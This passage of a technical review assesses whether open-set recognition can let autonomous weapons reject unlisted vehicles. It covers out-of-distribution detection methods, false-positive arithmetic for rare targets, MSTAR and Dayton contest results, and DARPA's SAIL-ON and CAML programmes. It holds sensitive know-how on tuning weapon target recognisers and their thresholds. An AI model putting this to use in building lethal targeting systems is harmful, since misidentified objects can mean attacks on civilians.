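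Real images can serve as outliers too. *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022) describes how to combine them with the energy score. An extra training penalty gives known images low energy and the sample outliers high energy, so engineers can set the threshold between them.

Civilian lorries, tractors and buses are obvious outliers to train a target recogniser on. They should help it answer "unknown" to a harvester, but would probably help less with a new enemy vehicle, which may look much more like the tanks on its list than like any of the outliers. Bendale and Boult point out more generally that a network can be trained on an "other" class for things its designers know about and don't care about, but not on every object it may meet.

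More recent work generates its outliers. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*, the 2025 paper on identifying drones by their radio signals, combines several of these methods:

1. It trains the network to put signals from the same type of drone close together in its feature space, and signals from different types far apart.
2. A second network generates artificial signals that imitate unknown drones, and the method keeps the ones that the classifier gets wrong.
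3. It retrains only the last layer on these and the real signals, leaving the features as they were.
4. It fits Weibull curves, as OpenMax does, to decide when a signal is unknown.

With 25 types of drone, the method reached 95.12% accuracy on known types alone and 96.08% in the open-set test. Earlier open-set methods had often lost accuracy on known types, so the main improvement is the small gap between these two figures. An earlier version of OpenMax that used generated outliers had improved results on simple monochrome images but not significantly on natural ones. The drone test used a single public dataset, so the method may be less accurate on signals from other receivers or places.

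### Rare targets and the false-positive rate

Papers usually report AUROC and the false-positive rate at 95% acceptance of known targets. To compute the false-positive rate, engineers set the threshold so that 95% of known inputs pass, then count the share of unknown inputs that also pass. In a weapon, each unknown object that passes is a potential false alarm.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can pass very different shares of unknown objects when their thresholds are set to accept 95% of known targets. Suppose detector A scores a tenth of unknown objects above every known target and the rest below all of them, while detector B scores a tenth of known targets below every unknown object and the rest above all of them. Both have an AUROC of 90%. At 95% acceptance, A passes 10% of unknown objects, but B passes all of them because its threshold has to fall among the low-scoring targets. At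 90% acceptance, B passes none, so it would be the better choice for a weapon whose user can accept missing one target in ten.

Neither measure reflects how rare targets are. Suppose a sensor looks at 10,000 objects, of which 100 are targets. A filter that passes 95% of the targets and 20% of the other objects yields 95 true detections and 1,980 false ones, so under 5% of its detections are correct. The table changes only the share of other objects that pass.

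| Share of other objects passed | True detections | False detections | Share of detections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95 | 1,980 | 4.6% |
| 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 95 | 99 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 10 | 91% |

A filter that passes 20% of unknown objects can still have a high AUROC. If the scores of known and unknown objects follow bell curves of equal width, a filter that accepts 95% of known objects and 20% of unknown ones has an AUROC of about 96%. Hendrycks and Gimpel call anything above 90% excellent, on a rough scale that they describe as debatable. Under the same assumption, cutting the false-positive rate to 1% requires an AUROC of about 99.75%, so most of the improvement that matters for rare targets is between 96% and 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel recognised this weakness and also reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike AUROC, depends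 on how common each group is.

The result also depends on where the filter comes in the recognition chain. If earlier stages have discarded most of the clutter and left 500 objects, 100 of them targets, the filter that passes 20% of clutter produces 80 false detections, and 54% of its detections are correct. However, the clutter that survives those stages is the clutter most like targets, so the filter may well pass more than 20% of it.

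### Confidence far from the training data

Besides developing their training method, Hein and colleagues proved a theorem about most networks then in use. These networks contain ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The units divide the input space into regions, and each raw score changes linearly within a region. The outermost regions extend to infinity.

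As an input moves away from the training data in a fixed direction, each score therefore eventually rises or falls at a constant rate. Unless two types have exactly the same rate, the gap between the leading score and the others keeps growing, and the softmax confidence approaches 100% even though the input is less and less like the training data. Suppose that at distance d the tank's score is 1 + 0.3d and the personnel carrier's is 1.2 + 0.2d. With only these two types, the softmax confidence for the tank is 48% at a distance of 1, 69% at 10 and 99% at 50.

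Temperature scaling divides the scores by a constant, which only moves the high confidence further from the training data. Hein and colleagues concluded that no technique that works on a classifier's output can identify these inputs. The energy score is a partial exception. All the raw scores can fall with distance while the gap between them widens, and the energy score would then reveal the unfamiliar input. But if the highest score rises, as the tank's does here, the energy score also makes the distant input look familiar.

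The theorem shows that nothing in the design of these networks makes their confidence fall with distance from the training data. It does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and no image can be arbitrarily far from the training data. The paper also showed that confidence does fall with distance in some classifiers. A radial basis function network adds up contributions from stored examples, and these contributions fade with distance, so it gives every type about the same probability when an input is far from its data. The paper called finding neural networks with the same property an important open problem.

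### What the learnability theorems prove

Even a better network could not detect every kind of novelty. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied when any method could learn to detect unknown inputs after training only on known examples. They call the problem learnable if, as the number of examples grows, a method's error approaches the best that its family of classifiers could achieve, for every combination of known and unknown inputs that the problem allows.

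If the problem allows any combination of known and unknown inputs, no method succeeds, except for trivial families of classifiers, because known and unknown inputs may overlap. Suppose an inflatable decoy produces exactly the same image as a T-72. The best answer is "T-72" if 10% of such images show decoys, and "unknown" if 90% do. The training set contains only real T-72s, so it is the same in both cases, and no method can learn from it which answer is right.

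The second result is more surprising, because it covers problems where known and unknown inputs never coincide. Learning still fails if the family of classifiers can accept infinitely many inputs as known and has limited flexibility, in a technical sense that normally guarantees success in ordinary classification. Suppose two armies use the same tank. In the first army, a few tanks carry a rare piece of equipment, but none of those tanks are in the training set. In the second, no tank carries it, and any vehicle that appears to is an unlisted type. The training images may be identical, but the right answer for a vehicle with the equipment is "tank" in the first case and "unknown" in the second. More images reduce the problem for any given piece of equipment, but a rarer one is always possible.

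Fang and colleagues prove similar results for AUROC, so the difficulty does not come only from choosing a threshold or from not knowing how common unknown objects are. They conclude that nobody should expect a single detection algorithm to work universally.

The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers every possible kind of novelty, but they do not show that OpenMax or the energy score must fail on a particular collection of images. Fang and colleagues also identify conditions that restore a guarantee. One is that only a finite number of inputs are possible and the family of classifiers is flexible enough. Digital images meet the first part, but the number of possible chips of 128 by 128 pixels with 256 brightness levels has more than 39,000 digits, so no training set could come close to covering them. A more useful condition is that unknown images differ clearly from known ones in both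 content and style. Handwritten digits and photographs of scenes differ in this way, but images of two tank models do not.

Garov and Chaudhuri (*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, 2025) worked out in more detail which assumptions are enough to make OOD detection learnable. They distinguish two kinds of success. In the stronger kind, engineers can calculate in advance how many training examples they need to reach a given error. In the weaker kind, a method eventually reaches that error, but nobody can calculate the number in advance.

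| Assumption about known and unknown inputs | Weaker guarantee | Stronger guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | No | No |
| A fixed minimum distance separates them | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a limited size |
| They never coincide, and the probability of one group varies smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a limited size |
| They never coincide, and the known region has no holes or dents | No, with two or more features | No |
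| As in the row above, and the known inputs are spread continuously over their region | Yes | No |

The result in the first row disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. The second row comes with a simple method that accepts an input only if no unknown object could be there. If the minimum distance between known and unknown objects is τ, the method accepts everything within τ of a training example and rejects the rest. This is almost the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1, so the theory gives some support to distance methods. The method's only errors are rejections of known objects in parts of the known region where it has no example yet.

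Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data have convenient properties such as this separation. If so, a high AUROC partly measures how different the benchmark's unknown images are from its known ones, and the score could be much lower when an unlisted vehicle closely resembles a listed one.

On a battlefield, an opponent can break the minimum-distance assumption, for example with a more accurate decoy. No value of τ can separate two identical pickups, one of which carries fighters, because the distance between them is zero in every image. The distance between two different vehicles depends on the sensor as well as the recogniser. When Novak and colleagues coarsened SAIP's radar images, the classifier gave listed names to about five times as many images of unlisted vehicles.

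## Open-set recognition tests on military targets and their readiness for weapons

How well a recogniser rejects unlisted objects in a test depends heavily on which objects the testers choose as unknown. If the library lists the T-62 tank but not the T-72, a T-72 is near novelty, an unlisted object that closely resembles a listed one. A house is far novelty because it resembles nothing in the library. A weapon can encounter both kinds. The usual experiment on military vehicles draws its known and unknown types from a single collection of images.

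### Unlisted vehicles from the same collection

Safaei and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the Army Research Laboratory used daylight and thermal images of eight vehicle types in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (2022). Six types were military, including the T-72, and two were civilian, a pickup and a sport vehicle. The images came from a US Army collection that, according to *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2023), consists of long video sequences filmed from one to five kilometres away. In each run, the researchers picked five types at random as known and left the other three as unknown.

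In their method, an ordinary classifier picks the most likely type, and a separate yes-or-no classifier for that type then accepts or rejects the image. Across all distances, the AUROC was 94.9% on daylight images and 92.9% on thermal ones. Scoring images by their highest softmax probability gave 94.7% and 92.0%, so the improvement was smaller than the variation between runs. The new method had a larger advantage in accuracy across six options, the five known types and "unknown". It scored about 86% on both kinds of image, against 81% and 78% for softmax. Unlike AUROC, that accuracy depends on where engineers set the threshold, so some of the gain may come from a better threshold rather than better separation of known and unknown types.

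Unknown types were harder to reject at longer range. On thermal images, the AUROC fell from 96.3% at one kilometre to 87.5% at three, where results also varied widely depending on which types were treated as unknown.

The same method reached only 73.6% on a standard collection of small everyday photographs, so the military images were a much easier test. One possible reason is that each video has 1,800 frames, and neighbouring frames look almost alike. If frames from the same video were used for both training and testing, known vehicles in the test would closely resemble the training images, and unlisted ones would not. The paper does not explain how the frames were divided.

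Li, Ren and colleagues, in *Threshold-Free Adaptive Open-Set Classifier for SAR Target Recognition*, used the MSTAR radar images for a test in which the unknown vehicles were more similar to the known ones. The seven known types included the T-62 tank and the BTR-60 personnel carrier, and the three unknown types were the T-72, the BTR-70 and the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle. Their method generates artificial unknown vehicles and trains the classifier to give them an eighth answer, "unknown", so it needs no threshold. It was correct on 91.7% of the test images, compared with 69.6% for OpenMax and 86.3% for the method of Safaei and colleagues.

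That single figure doesn't show how often the classifier gave a listed name to an unlisted vehicle, which is what a weapon's user would most want to know. The test had 2,425 images, 587 of them of unlisted vehicles, so 91.7% accuracy means about 202 errors. The classifier could have given a listed name to anywhere from none of the unlisted vehicles to about a third of them, depending on how many of the errors were on listed vehicles.

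Li and colleagues also ran no test with the vehicle blanked out. The ground in an MSTAR image helps identify the vehicle on it, so a network might reject a T-72 partly because the ground is unfamiliar. Outside the dataset, a T-72 could be parked on the same field as a T-62, and the background would not help tell them apart.

### From a similar tank to random noise

Inkawhich (2023), in *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, compared near and far novelty in one experiment at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. A network first learned general features from about 100,000 unlabelled radar images, roughly 90% of them showing ships and none showing MSTAR vehicles. Inkawhich then trained a small classifier on seven MSTAR types, using at most 25 labelled images of each. In one version, he used the unlabelled images as examples of outliers and trained the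 classifier to give low-confidence predictions for them.

The table gives the AUROC with 25 images per type, averaged over 250 runs.

| Unknown objects | Ordinary training | Training with sample outliers |
|---|---|---|
| The three other MSTAR types | 81.7% | 84.0% |
| Simulated vehicles on three kinds of ground | 52.5% to 68.3% | 87.2% to 97.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 22.2% | 95.8% |
| Random noise | 21.3% | 99.5% |

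When trained without sample outliers, the classifier did worst on the inputs least like vehicles. Its AUROC on random noise was 21.3%, meaning that noise got a higher score than a real listed vehicle in nearly four of every five pairs. Inkawhich called this surprising and left it for later study. Adding ships to the training data as sample outliers nearly eliminated the problem, although ships look nothing like digits or noise.

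The sample outliers improved rejection of other MSTAR vehicles by only 2.3 points. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 84% means that a threshold accepting 95% of listed vehicles also accepts about 59% of unlisted ones. More images of the listed types would help, since the AUROC rose from 56% with one image per type to 67% with five. But an army is likely to have the fewest images of an enemy's newest vehicles.

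Inkawhich also tested whether the classifier, trained on images taken at a depression angle of 17°, could reject unlisted vehicles and still accept listed ones from a new angle. Listed vehicles seen at 30° scored about as low as unlisted ones, so a threshold strict enough to reject the unlisted vehicles would also reject most of the listed ones at 30°. A looser threshold would accept many unlisted vehicles, and he concluded that this design could not do both.

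The score measures how unfamiliar an image is, and an image can be unfamiliar either because the tank is unlisted or because a listed tank is seen from an unfamiliar angle. Adding an "unknown" answer like Inkawhich's might catch many of the wrong names that Shaya found across angle gaps, but it could also turn many correct identifications into missed targets.

### Where the outliers come from

In an earlier study from the same researcher's group, *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*, Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021) made the sample outliers harder by altering each image to fool the network, much as Hein and colleagues had done with noise. The group reported that this nearly doubled detection of unknown objects over a baseline "in key settings". The method also did well when all the training images of listed vehicles were simulations, which is useful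 because an army may have a computer model of an enemy vehicle but no radar images of it.

Sisti and Bennette (2022), in *Open-set recognition for automatic target recognition*, compared ways of obtaining outlier examples for overhead and radar images. They argue that a network usually has to learn which features separate known objects from unknown ones, and that it can learn this from outliers. Inkawhich's results show that the choice of outliers matters a great deal. Using ships as outliers helped his classifier reject noise and simulated lorries but did very little to help it tell one armoured vehicle from another.

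In a 2017 project at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, Bapst, Tran and colleagues trained two template-based recognisers on computer-generated images of military aircraft and tested them on real images (*Open set recognition of aircraft in aerial imagery using synthetic template models*). They counted anything that was not a target as "unknown", which made the test easier than telling two similar aircraft apart. The recognisers separated targets from non-targets, but the engineers still needed some knowledge of the real target to relate scores on synthetic images to scores on real ones. With only a computer model of a new aircraft, they could not have set a reliable threshold. The project came five years before the work that Safaei and colleagues believed was the first on open-set classification for ATR, and SAIP could already return "unknown" in the 1990s.

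### New types in new places

The Air Force Research Laboratory also helps run a yearly public contest, which comes closer to field conditions because its organisers hold back the answers. The images come from aircraft flown over Dayton, Ohio, and the ten listed types are civilian vehicles, from saloon cars to lorries with trailers.

*Multi-modal Aerial View Object Classification Challenge Results* (Low, Nina and colleagues, 2023) describes the first contest to measure rejection of unknown objects. These ranged from cars towing trailers, which are close to the known classes, to aeroplanes and people on foot. The contest combined them all in one AUROC, so the results do not show which kinds the entries missed. On radar images, the ten best entries had AUROCs between 44% and 85%.

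Entries that recognised the listed vehicles well did not always reject unlisted ones well. In the part of the contest that allowed both radar and optical images, the winner classified 89.6% of the listed vehicles correctly but had an AUROC of 68% for detecting unlisted ones. The third-placed entry classified 69.8% correctly and had an AUROC of 85%. The contest's scoring gave accuracy three times the weight of AUROC, which favoured entries like the winner's.

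For 2024 the organisers took the training and test images from different parts of the area. *Multi-modal Aerial View Image Challenge* (Low, Nina and colleagues, 2024) reports the results on 2,000 images of listed vehicles and 2,000 of other objects.

| Place in the 2024 contest | Listed vehicles named correctly | AUROC for rejecting other objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.9% | 83% |
| 2 | 38.9% | 69% |
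| 3 | 35.1% | 49% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 24% |
| 5 to 8 | 8.5% to 10.4% | 100% |

The best accuracy on radar images had been 63.2% the year before. Accuracy most likely fell because of the new locations, though the organisers also changed one listed type and the mix of unknown objects. The fourth-placed team's score ranked unlisted objects above listed ones three times out of four, so reversing it would have given a better detector than the second-placed team's.

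The perfect AUROCs are odd, because those four entries named vehicles no better than chance. They may have picked up some difference between the two groups of images that was unrelated to the vehicles. The paper outlines only the three best entries, so it is unclear how these four got their perfect scores.

The winning team also trained its network on the unlabelled test images. It ran the network on them, kept the highest-scoring answers, retrained on those and repeated this until accuracy stopped rising. Leading teams in 2023 had done something similar. A missile arriving at a new town would have no such set of images to retrain on.

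*4th Multi-modal Aerial View Image Challenge* (Inkawhich, Thorp and colleagues, 2025) started from the 2024 design and scored entries on images that competitors could not see. The winning radar entry, which *CSRN* (2025) describes, identified 31.8% of the vehicles correctly. Test sets differ from year to year, so this does not necessarily mean that the methods got worse.

These contests are harsh in that many of the errors are probably confusions between saloon cars and SUVs, which would rarely matter to a weapon. But the contests combine unlisted types with unfamiliar places, which none of the military experiments above does.

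### Vision-language models

A vision-language model, such as the widely used CLIP, learns from images paired with captions. It turns an image and a phrase into two lists of numbers that are close together if the phrase describes the image. A user can type "combine harvester" and get a score for how well it matches an image, even if nobody trained the model on harvesters as a class. With such a model, the target library is a list of phrases that a soldier could extend in the field, without the thousands of labelled images that retraining an algorithm may require.

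This loosens the closed-world assumption but doesn't remove it. The usual procedure still divides a total probability of 100% among the phrases the user types, so someone has to think of adding "harvester" or "house".

The evidence so far on radar images is discouraging. Shaya used CLIP and SARCLIP, a version for radar, as fixed feature extractors, and in his early tests both were much worse at naming listed vehicles than networks trained specifically on MSTAR. These tests did not measure how well the models reject unlisted vehicles. CLIP's difficulty is not surprising, since a tank in a radar image is a cluster of bright points that looks little like a photograph of a tank.

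The winning entry in the 2024 contest borrowed an idea from these models. It turned the pattern of radar reflections in each image into a text description and used a text encoder to help set up its classifier. It had the best AUROC of any top-ten entry that identified vehicles more accurately than chance. But it needed extensive retraining on radar images and still chose among ten fixed names, so it did not test whether a user could add a vehicle type by describing it.

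Other researchers want such models to assist an analyst. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes an assistant that would detect objects, compare images and write labels. An analyst could ask it why an image looks odd, which is more useful than being told only that the target is "unknown". A weapon would need a score with a known error rate, because a fluent description of the wrong vehicle would be no safer than a wrong label.

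The prospects are better for drones with ordinary cameras, because the photographs these models learn from include many tanks, tractors and buses. The models could also describe a scene, for example a tractor towing a tank. It is reasonable to hope for better results, but none of the experiments described here measured how well, in daylight or thermal video, these models reject military vehicles that are not on their list.

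### What fielded weapons are known to reject

Some fielded weapons, including the Brimstone missile and reportedly the Russian Molniya, reject objects. Public accounts describe how these weapons work, in the Molniya's case according to an outside expert, but do not establish how often they reject a bus or an unlisted tank.

None of the experiments above tested a weapon. A manufacturer may have put a better method into one and tested it in secret. Armed forces hold radar and thermal images of foreign vehicles that university researchers never see. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which published the trade-off between new angles and unlisted vehicles, may well have studied it further on classified data. Such work could show that rejection is either more or less reliable than the public results suggest. Outsiders cannot check it, so they should give little weight to claims based on it.

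Warner and Patel (2024), in *Characterizing open-set ATR methods to detect out of distribution data*, found that yes-or-no classifiers like those of Safaei and colleagues identified unknown images better than OpenMax when added to a ship classifier for satellite photographs. They write that this "enables an operator to know whether to believe classification results". That claim needs care, because an imperfect detector gives the operator a useful hint but also passes some unknown ships as known.

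The software that Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio describe in *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR* offers a more exact guarantee. It gives a set of possible types, such as "T-62 or T-72", and the user chooses how often the set may omit the true type. A weapon could then be set to fire only if every type in the set was a permitted target. But such guarantees, like temperature scaling, generally hold only for images like those used in calibration, and images from a new battlefield may differ.

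### Readiness and the missing tests

On the public evidence, open-set recognition is ready to help analysts but not to decide alone whether a weapon should attack. An analyst can check a wrong label against the image, whereas a weapon acting alone would attack the mislabelled object. Existing methods can reliably reject objects very unlike the listed targets if engineers train them with outliers, so they would be a sensible safeguard on a weapon that would otherwise have none. The main obstacles are unlisted objects that resemble listed targets, and listed targets that the methods wrongly reject when seen under new conditions. Recognition is easier when a weapon searches a place with very few kinds of object, such as an air base holding known bombers.

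Several tests that could change this judgement are missing from the public record described here:

- **Military vehicles in new terrain.** The test would need unlisted types and unfamiliar ground together, as in the Dayton contests.
- **Altered vehicles beside unlisted ones.** A T-72 under a metal shed and an unlisted tank should be in the same test, because a threshold that handles one badly may look good on the other.
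- **Whole scenes.** The vehicle experiments used images already cut out around an object. Rocks, sheds and houses that a real detector would pass along hardly appear in them.
- **A threshold fixed in advance.** A weapon has to use a single threshold, chosen before it meets the enemy, and an AUROC does not test that choice.

To show with 95% confidence that a recogniser accepts fewer than one unlisted object in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 independent unlisted objects, with none accepted. Li and colleagues had 587 images of unlisted vehicles, so even a perfect result could support a limit of only about one in 200. Those images also showed just three vehicle types, so for predicting how the recogniser will treat a fourth type, they are closer to three independent trials than to 587.

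## DARPA's programmes on novelty and machine competence

An operator can see from an "unknown" label that an object is unfamiliar, but a system that has to keep acting must also choose what to do next. In 2019 DARPA announced two programmes on this problem. In Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), research teams built systems meant to detect unannounced changes, identify them, and adapt. In Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), teams built systems meant to report how well they would do a task and under which conditions.

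DARPA's 2019 call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)*, defines novel situations as those that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". It notes that open-set classifiers can recognise new classes but do not cover changes in environment, task or goals.

### How SAIL-ON evaluators built and hid novelties

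Researchers had often tested their systems on novelties they had invented themselves, and so had anticipated. According to *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), DARPA's SAIL-ON programme ran from 2019 to 2023, with ten teams building agents and six separate teams evaluating them. The evaluators wrote software that generated novelties in games such as Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds, and in image and activity recognition. Holder and colleagues write as insiders, and one of them, Ted Senator, managed the programme at DARPA.

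The programme sorted novelties into eight types, which Holder and colleagues illustrate with chess. A change to an object might add columns to the board, and a change of goal might require a player to capture one of each type of piece to win. By the end of the programme, each agent had to handle all eight types in three domains and in a military simulation.

The Monopoly evaluators, who worked at the University of Southern California, published a sample generator for practice but kept the one for the evaluations secret, as Kejriwal and Thomas (2025) describe in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*. Some of their changes look trivial but affect play. Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, share a colour, and a player must own both before building on either. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, its owner can build on it at once, but if both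 turn lime green, nothing important changes.

The evaluators did not keep the novelties entirely secret. They periodically released a few they had already used, to help the teams improve, and relied on the teams' good faith not to exploit software cues. The teams also knew that every tournament would contain a change, but not which change or when it would come.

### A Monopoly tournament from start to finish

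*Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports evaluations in which a tournament lasted 100 games and began with ordinary Monopoly. At some point, perhaps the fifth game, the evaluators introduced one novelty and kept it for the remaining games. The agent could not stop to retrain.

Thai and colleagues illustrate how their agent works with an example in which the fine for leaving jail changes. The agent's model of the game includes the standard $50 fine, so when a player with $500 pays the fine, the agent predicts a balance of $450. The balance in the simulator is $477, so the model must be wrong, and the agent signals that it has detected a novelty.

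To find out what changed, the program deletes the $50 fine from its rules, tries every value from $1 to $500, and discards those that don't reproduce the observed balance. Only $23 remains. The agent then puts the new fine into its own simulation of Monopoly. Before each decision, it plays out every available move several times for a few steps, estimates how good the resulting positions are, and picks the move with the best average. For the outside evaluation, the team replaced much of the logic program that infers the fine with faster Python code.

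Evaluators scored detection and adaptation separately. A tournament counted as correctly detected only if the agent signalled after the change and never before it. For adaptation, they compared the agent with a baseline player that had no means of handling novelty. Holder and colleagues give two ratios:

reaction performance = agent's win rate after the change ÷ baseline's win rate before it

task improvement = agent's win rate after the change ÷ (agent's + baseline's win rates after it)

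Suppose the baseline wins 65% of games before a severe change and 40% after it, while the agent wins 60% after it. The agent's reaction performance is 60 ÷ 65, or 92%, so it plays nearly as well after the change as the baseline did before it. Its task improvement is 60 ÷ (60 + 40), or 60%, where 50% would mean it did no better than the baseline. The evaluators also scored the first and last tenths of the games after the change separately, to see how quickly an agent adapted and how well it eventually played.

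### Detection and adaptation in the published results

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, report an early evaluation in which the two abilities were only loosely connected. Their agent, from Arizona State and Tufts universities, was the best of those tested on most measures. The table gives its results for the hardest novelties.

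| Novelty | Tournaments in which the agent correctly detected it | Games the agent won | Games the best competitor won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% | 64% |
| New classes of object or action | 48% | 29% | 43% |
| Changed attributes, such as rents | 75% | 62% | 46% |
| Changed layout or colour sets | 32% | 82% | 68% |

The agent missed most of the layout changes and still won more often than in ordinary Monopoly. It detected new classes more often, but lost most of those games. Holder and colleagues conclude that, in general, performance after a novelty does not depend directly on detecting it, because some agents use methods that the change barely affects. A Monopoly player can succeed without noticing a new rule, but a missile that does not notice that the object ahead is new may still hit it, which would be an error.

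By 2023 the Arizona State and Tufts group had a much stronger agent. Thai and colleagues report results from outside evaluators on more than 60 novelties and at least 600 tournaments. The agent detected the change in every group of tests except the hardest changes to relations between objects, where its detection rate was 80%. It raised no false alarms, and it won roughly 74% to 99% of games after a change, depending on the group.

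The failures came from novelties that only particular moves would reveal. In one example, a player who owns a complete colour group must build on all its properties at once or lose the new buildings at the end of the move. An agent that never completes the group, which is difficult for the expensive green properties, never encounters the rule.

The group's own comparison suggests that many novelties did limited damage. The agent won 68% to 76% of games with its novelty handling switched off and 82% to 90% with it on, an increase of 7 to 17 percentage points. Holder and colleagues concede that the secrecy that makes such tests fair also prevents peer reviewers from verifying the scores.

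### A simulated attack on missile sites

SAIL-ON's military test used a simulated strike instead of a board game. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes a scenario in which an AI-controlled fighter jet must destroy an ammunition store defended by two surface-to-air missile launchers. The agent has learned the missiles' range. When the range increases, an agent without novelty handling loses its jet and keeps losing others the same way. Other planned novelties include decoy launchers, sensors that send false data, and a civilian town near the target.

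An agent scores 1 for destroying the target without losses, 0.5 for aborting safely and 0 for failing. An agent that maximises its expected score will therefore attack whenever it estimates its chance of success at more than 50%. This scoring corresponds to an abstention penalty of 0.5 in Chow's rule, and treats failure as only twice as bad as turning back.

The scoring also counts any agent that aborts as having detected the novelty, so an agent that always turned back would earn half marks without recognising anything. The measures include friendly casualties but not harm to the civilian town. Chadwick and colleagues present the design of the test rather than agents' scores, and they were already planning a richer scenario.

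### The formal account of novelty

DARPA wanted an accepted theory of novelty, with measures of how difficult each novelty would be for an AI system. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) offered a common framework for fields that had used the term "novelty" inconsistently. It distinguishes between tolerating, detecting and adapting to a novelty, and defines a family of novelty types.

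The notation of Thai and colleagues shows what such a definition can look like. They describe a game by its players n, possible states S, actions A, transition probabilities T (which state follows which action) and rewards R. A novelty turns the game

(n, S, A, T, R) into (n, S′, A′, T′, R′)

The new jail fine changes only T, because the same payment now leads to a different balance. A new kind of action changes A as well.

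Researchers disagree about what a novelty should be measured against. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) defines it as the difference between two environments and contrasts this with Boult and colleagues' definition, which is relative to an agent. An enemy tank that has been in service for twenty years but is missing from a target library is new to the recogniser even though nothing in the environment has changed, so the agent-based definition is the useful one for target recognition. Under that definition, a missile that flies 51 kilometres is also new to a system whose model gives its range as 50. Chadwick and colleagues set such cases aside as "nuisance" novelties, a term they take from Boult's group, because they would hardly affect the agent.

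The programme did not produce a theory that measures difficulty. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) describes Pat Langley's related 2020 framework for environments that change around goal-directed physical agents, and notes that such frameworks do not assess how complex a domain is. Two years after the programme, Holder and colleagues still saw no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, partly because difficulty depends on the agent. An army therefore had no theory for rating two sets of novelties as equally hard, and could not use a system's score on one to predict its performance on the other.

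In 2024 Kejriwal, who had worked on the Monopoly evaluations, published an assessment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* with researchers in Texas and Maryland. According to Cohen's *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?*, they grade open-world learning as weak if a system detects the unexpected, semi-strong if it can also characterise it, and strong if it adapts in real time. Holder and colleagues' findings from SAIL-ON complicate that order, because characterising a novelty did not significantly help agents adapt to it.

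The assessment also proposes that the people who build an AI system should never evaluate it. Kejriwal compares this to blind clinical trials and wants funders to require plans for robustness. He thinks DARPA's similar practice is neither widespread nor strict enough. He has an interest in this because he has run such evaluations, but he may be right, because in most of the earlier experiments on military images, the researchers who designed the method also chose the unknown vehicles.

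### CAML's competence statements

DARPA started CAML because learning systems could not show users what strategy they would follow, how complete their training was for a task or how likely they were to succeed (DARPA, *CAML*). It planned three years of research and one of demonstrations (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2019).

The programme aimed to produce a "competency statement" that described the system's strategy and expected performance in terms people could understand. An invented example for a drone might read: "In bright sun, from directly overhead, this recogniser identifies the vehicle type correctly 60% to 70% of the time." A commander could read such a statement before launching anything because it covers a class of situations, whereas a confidence score applies to a single answer.

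*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) lists four tests that DARPA set for such statements:

- **Coverage:** whether the system has captured every influence on its competence.
- **Correctness:** whether it knows the effect of each influence.
- **Fidelity:** whether it predicts its level of competence accurately.
- **Reliability:** whether it then maintains that level.

*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (2022) reports one CAML team's second-year results. The team's system identified more than 95% of the conditions that controlled competence. It correctly predicted the learning agent's strategy in 90% of trials, and in 100% when it could give a distribution of likely strategies, which is a weaker claim than naming one. If the system judged an image classifier more than 99% likely to fail, it offered the operator an alternative.

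For fidelity, the team used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better, and always saying 50% earns 0.25. Applied to the Air Force missile detector, and assuming that it stated 90% every time and was right 25% of the time, the calculation is:

0.25 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.75 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.61

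Had the same detector stated 25%, it would have scored 0.19.

Testers can calculate the 95% coverage figure only against a list of the conditions that matter, and that list cannot include unforeseen ones. The system in the 2022 paper could identify a "sunny" condition because it had a representation of one. If it had no representation of tyres on a bomber's wings, it could have issued its usual statement for sunny weather, and the statement would have been wrong.

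*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* describes the same problem in general terms. A machine's self-confidence is no evidence that its self-assessment is valid, because the data behind the assessment come largely from its own model of the task. An external standard of competence gives only limited protection against this error. The paper compares the risk to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overrate themselves, and the missile detector fits that comparison well.

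### From Monopoly to the battlefield

By 2026, the documented results of both programmes were mostly academic. Several SAIL-ON teams published in a 2025 special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, introduced by Holder and colleagues. The CAML team planned to extend its work to controlling swarms of drones. SAIL-ON's sponsors had hoped for more, including self-driving military vehicles, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to Teach an AI Novelty?* (2020).

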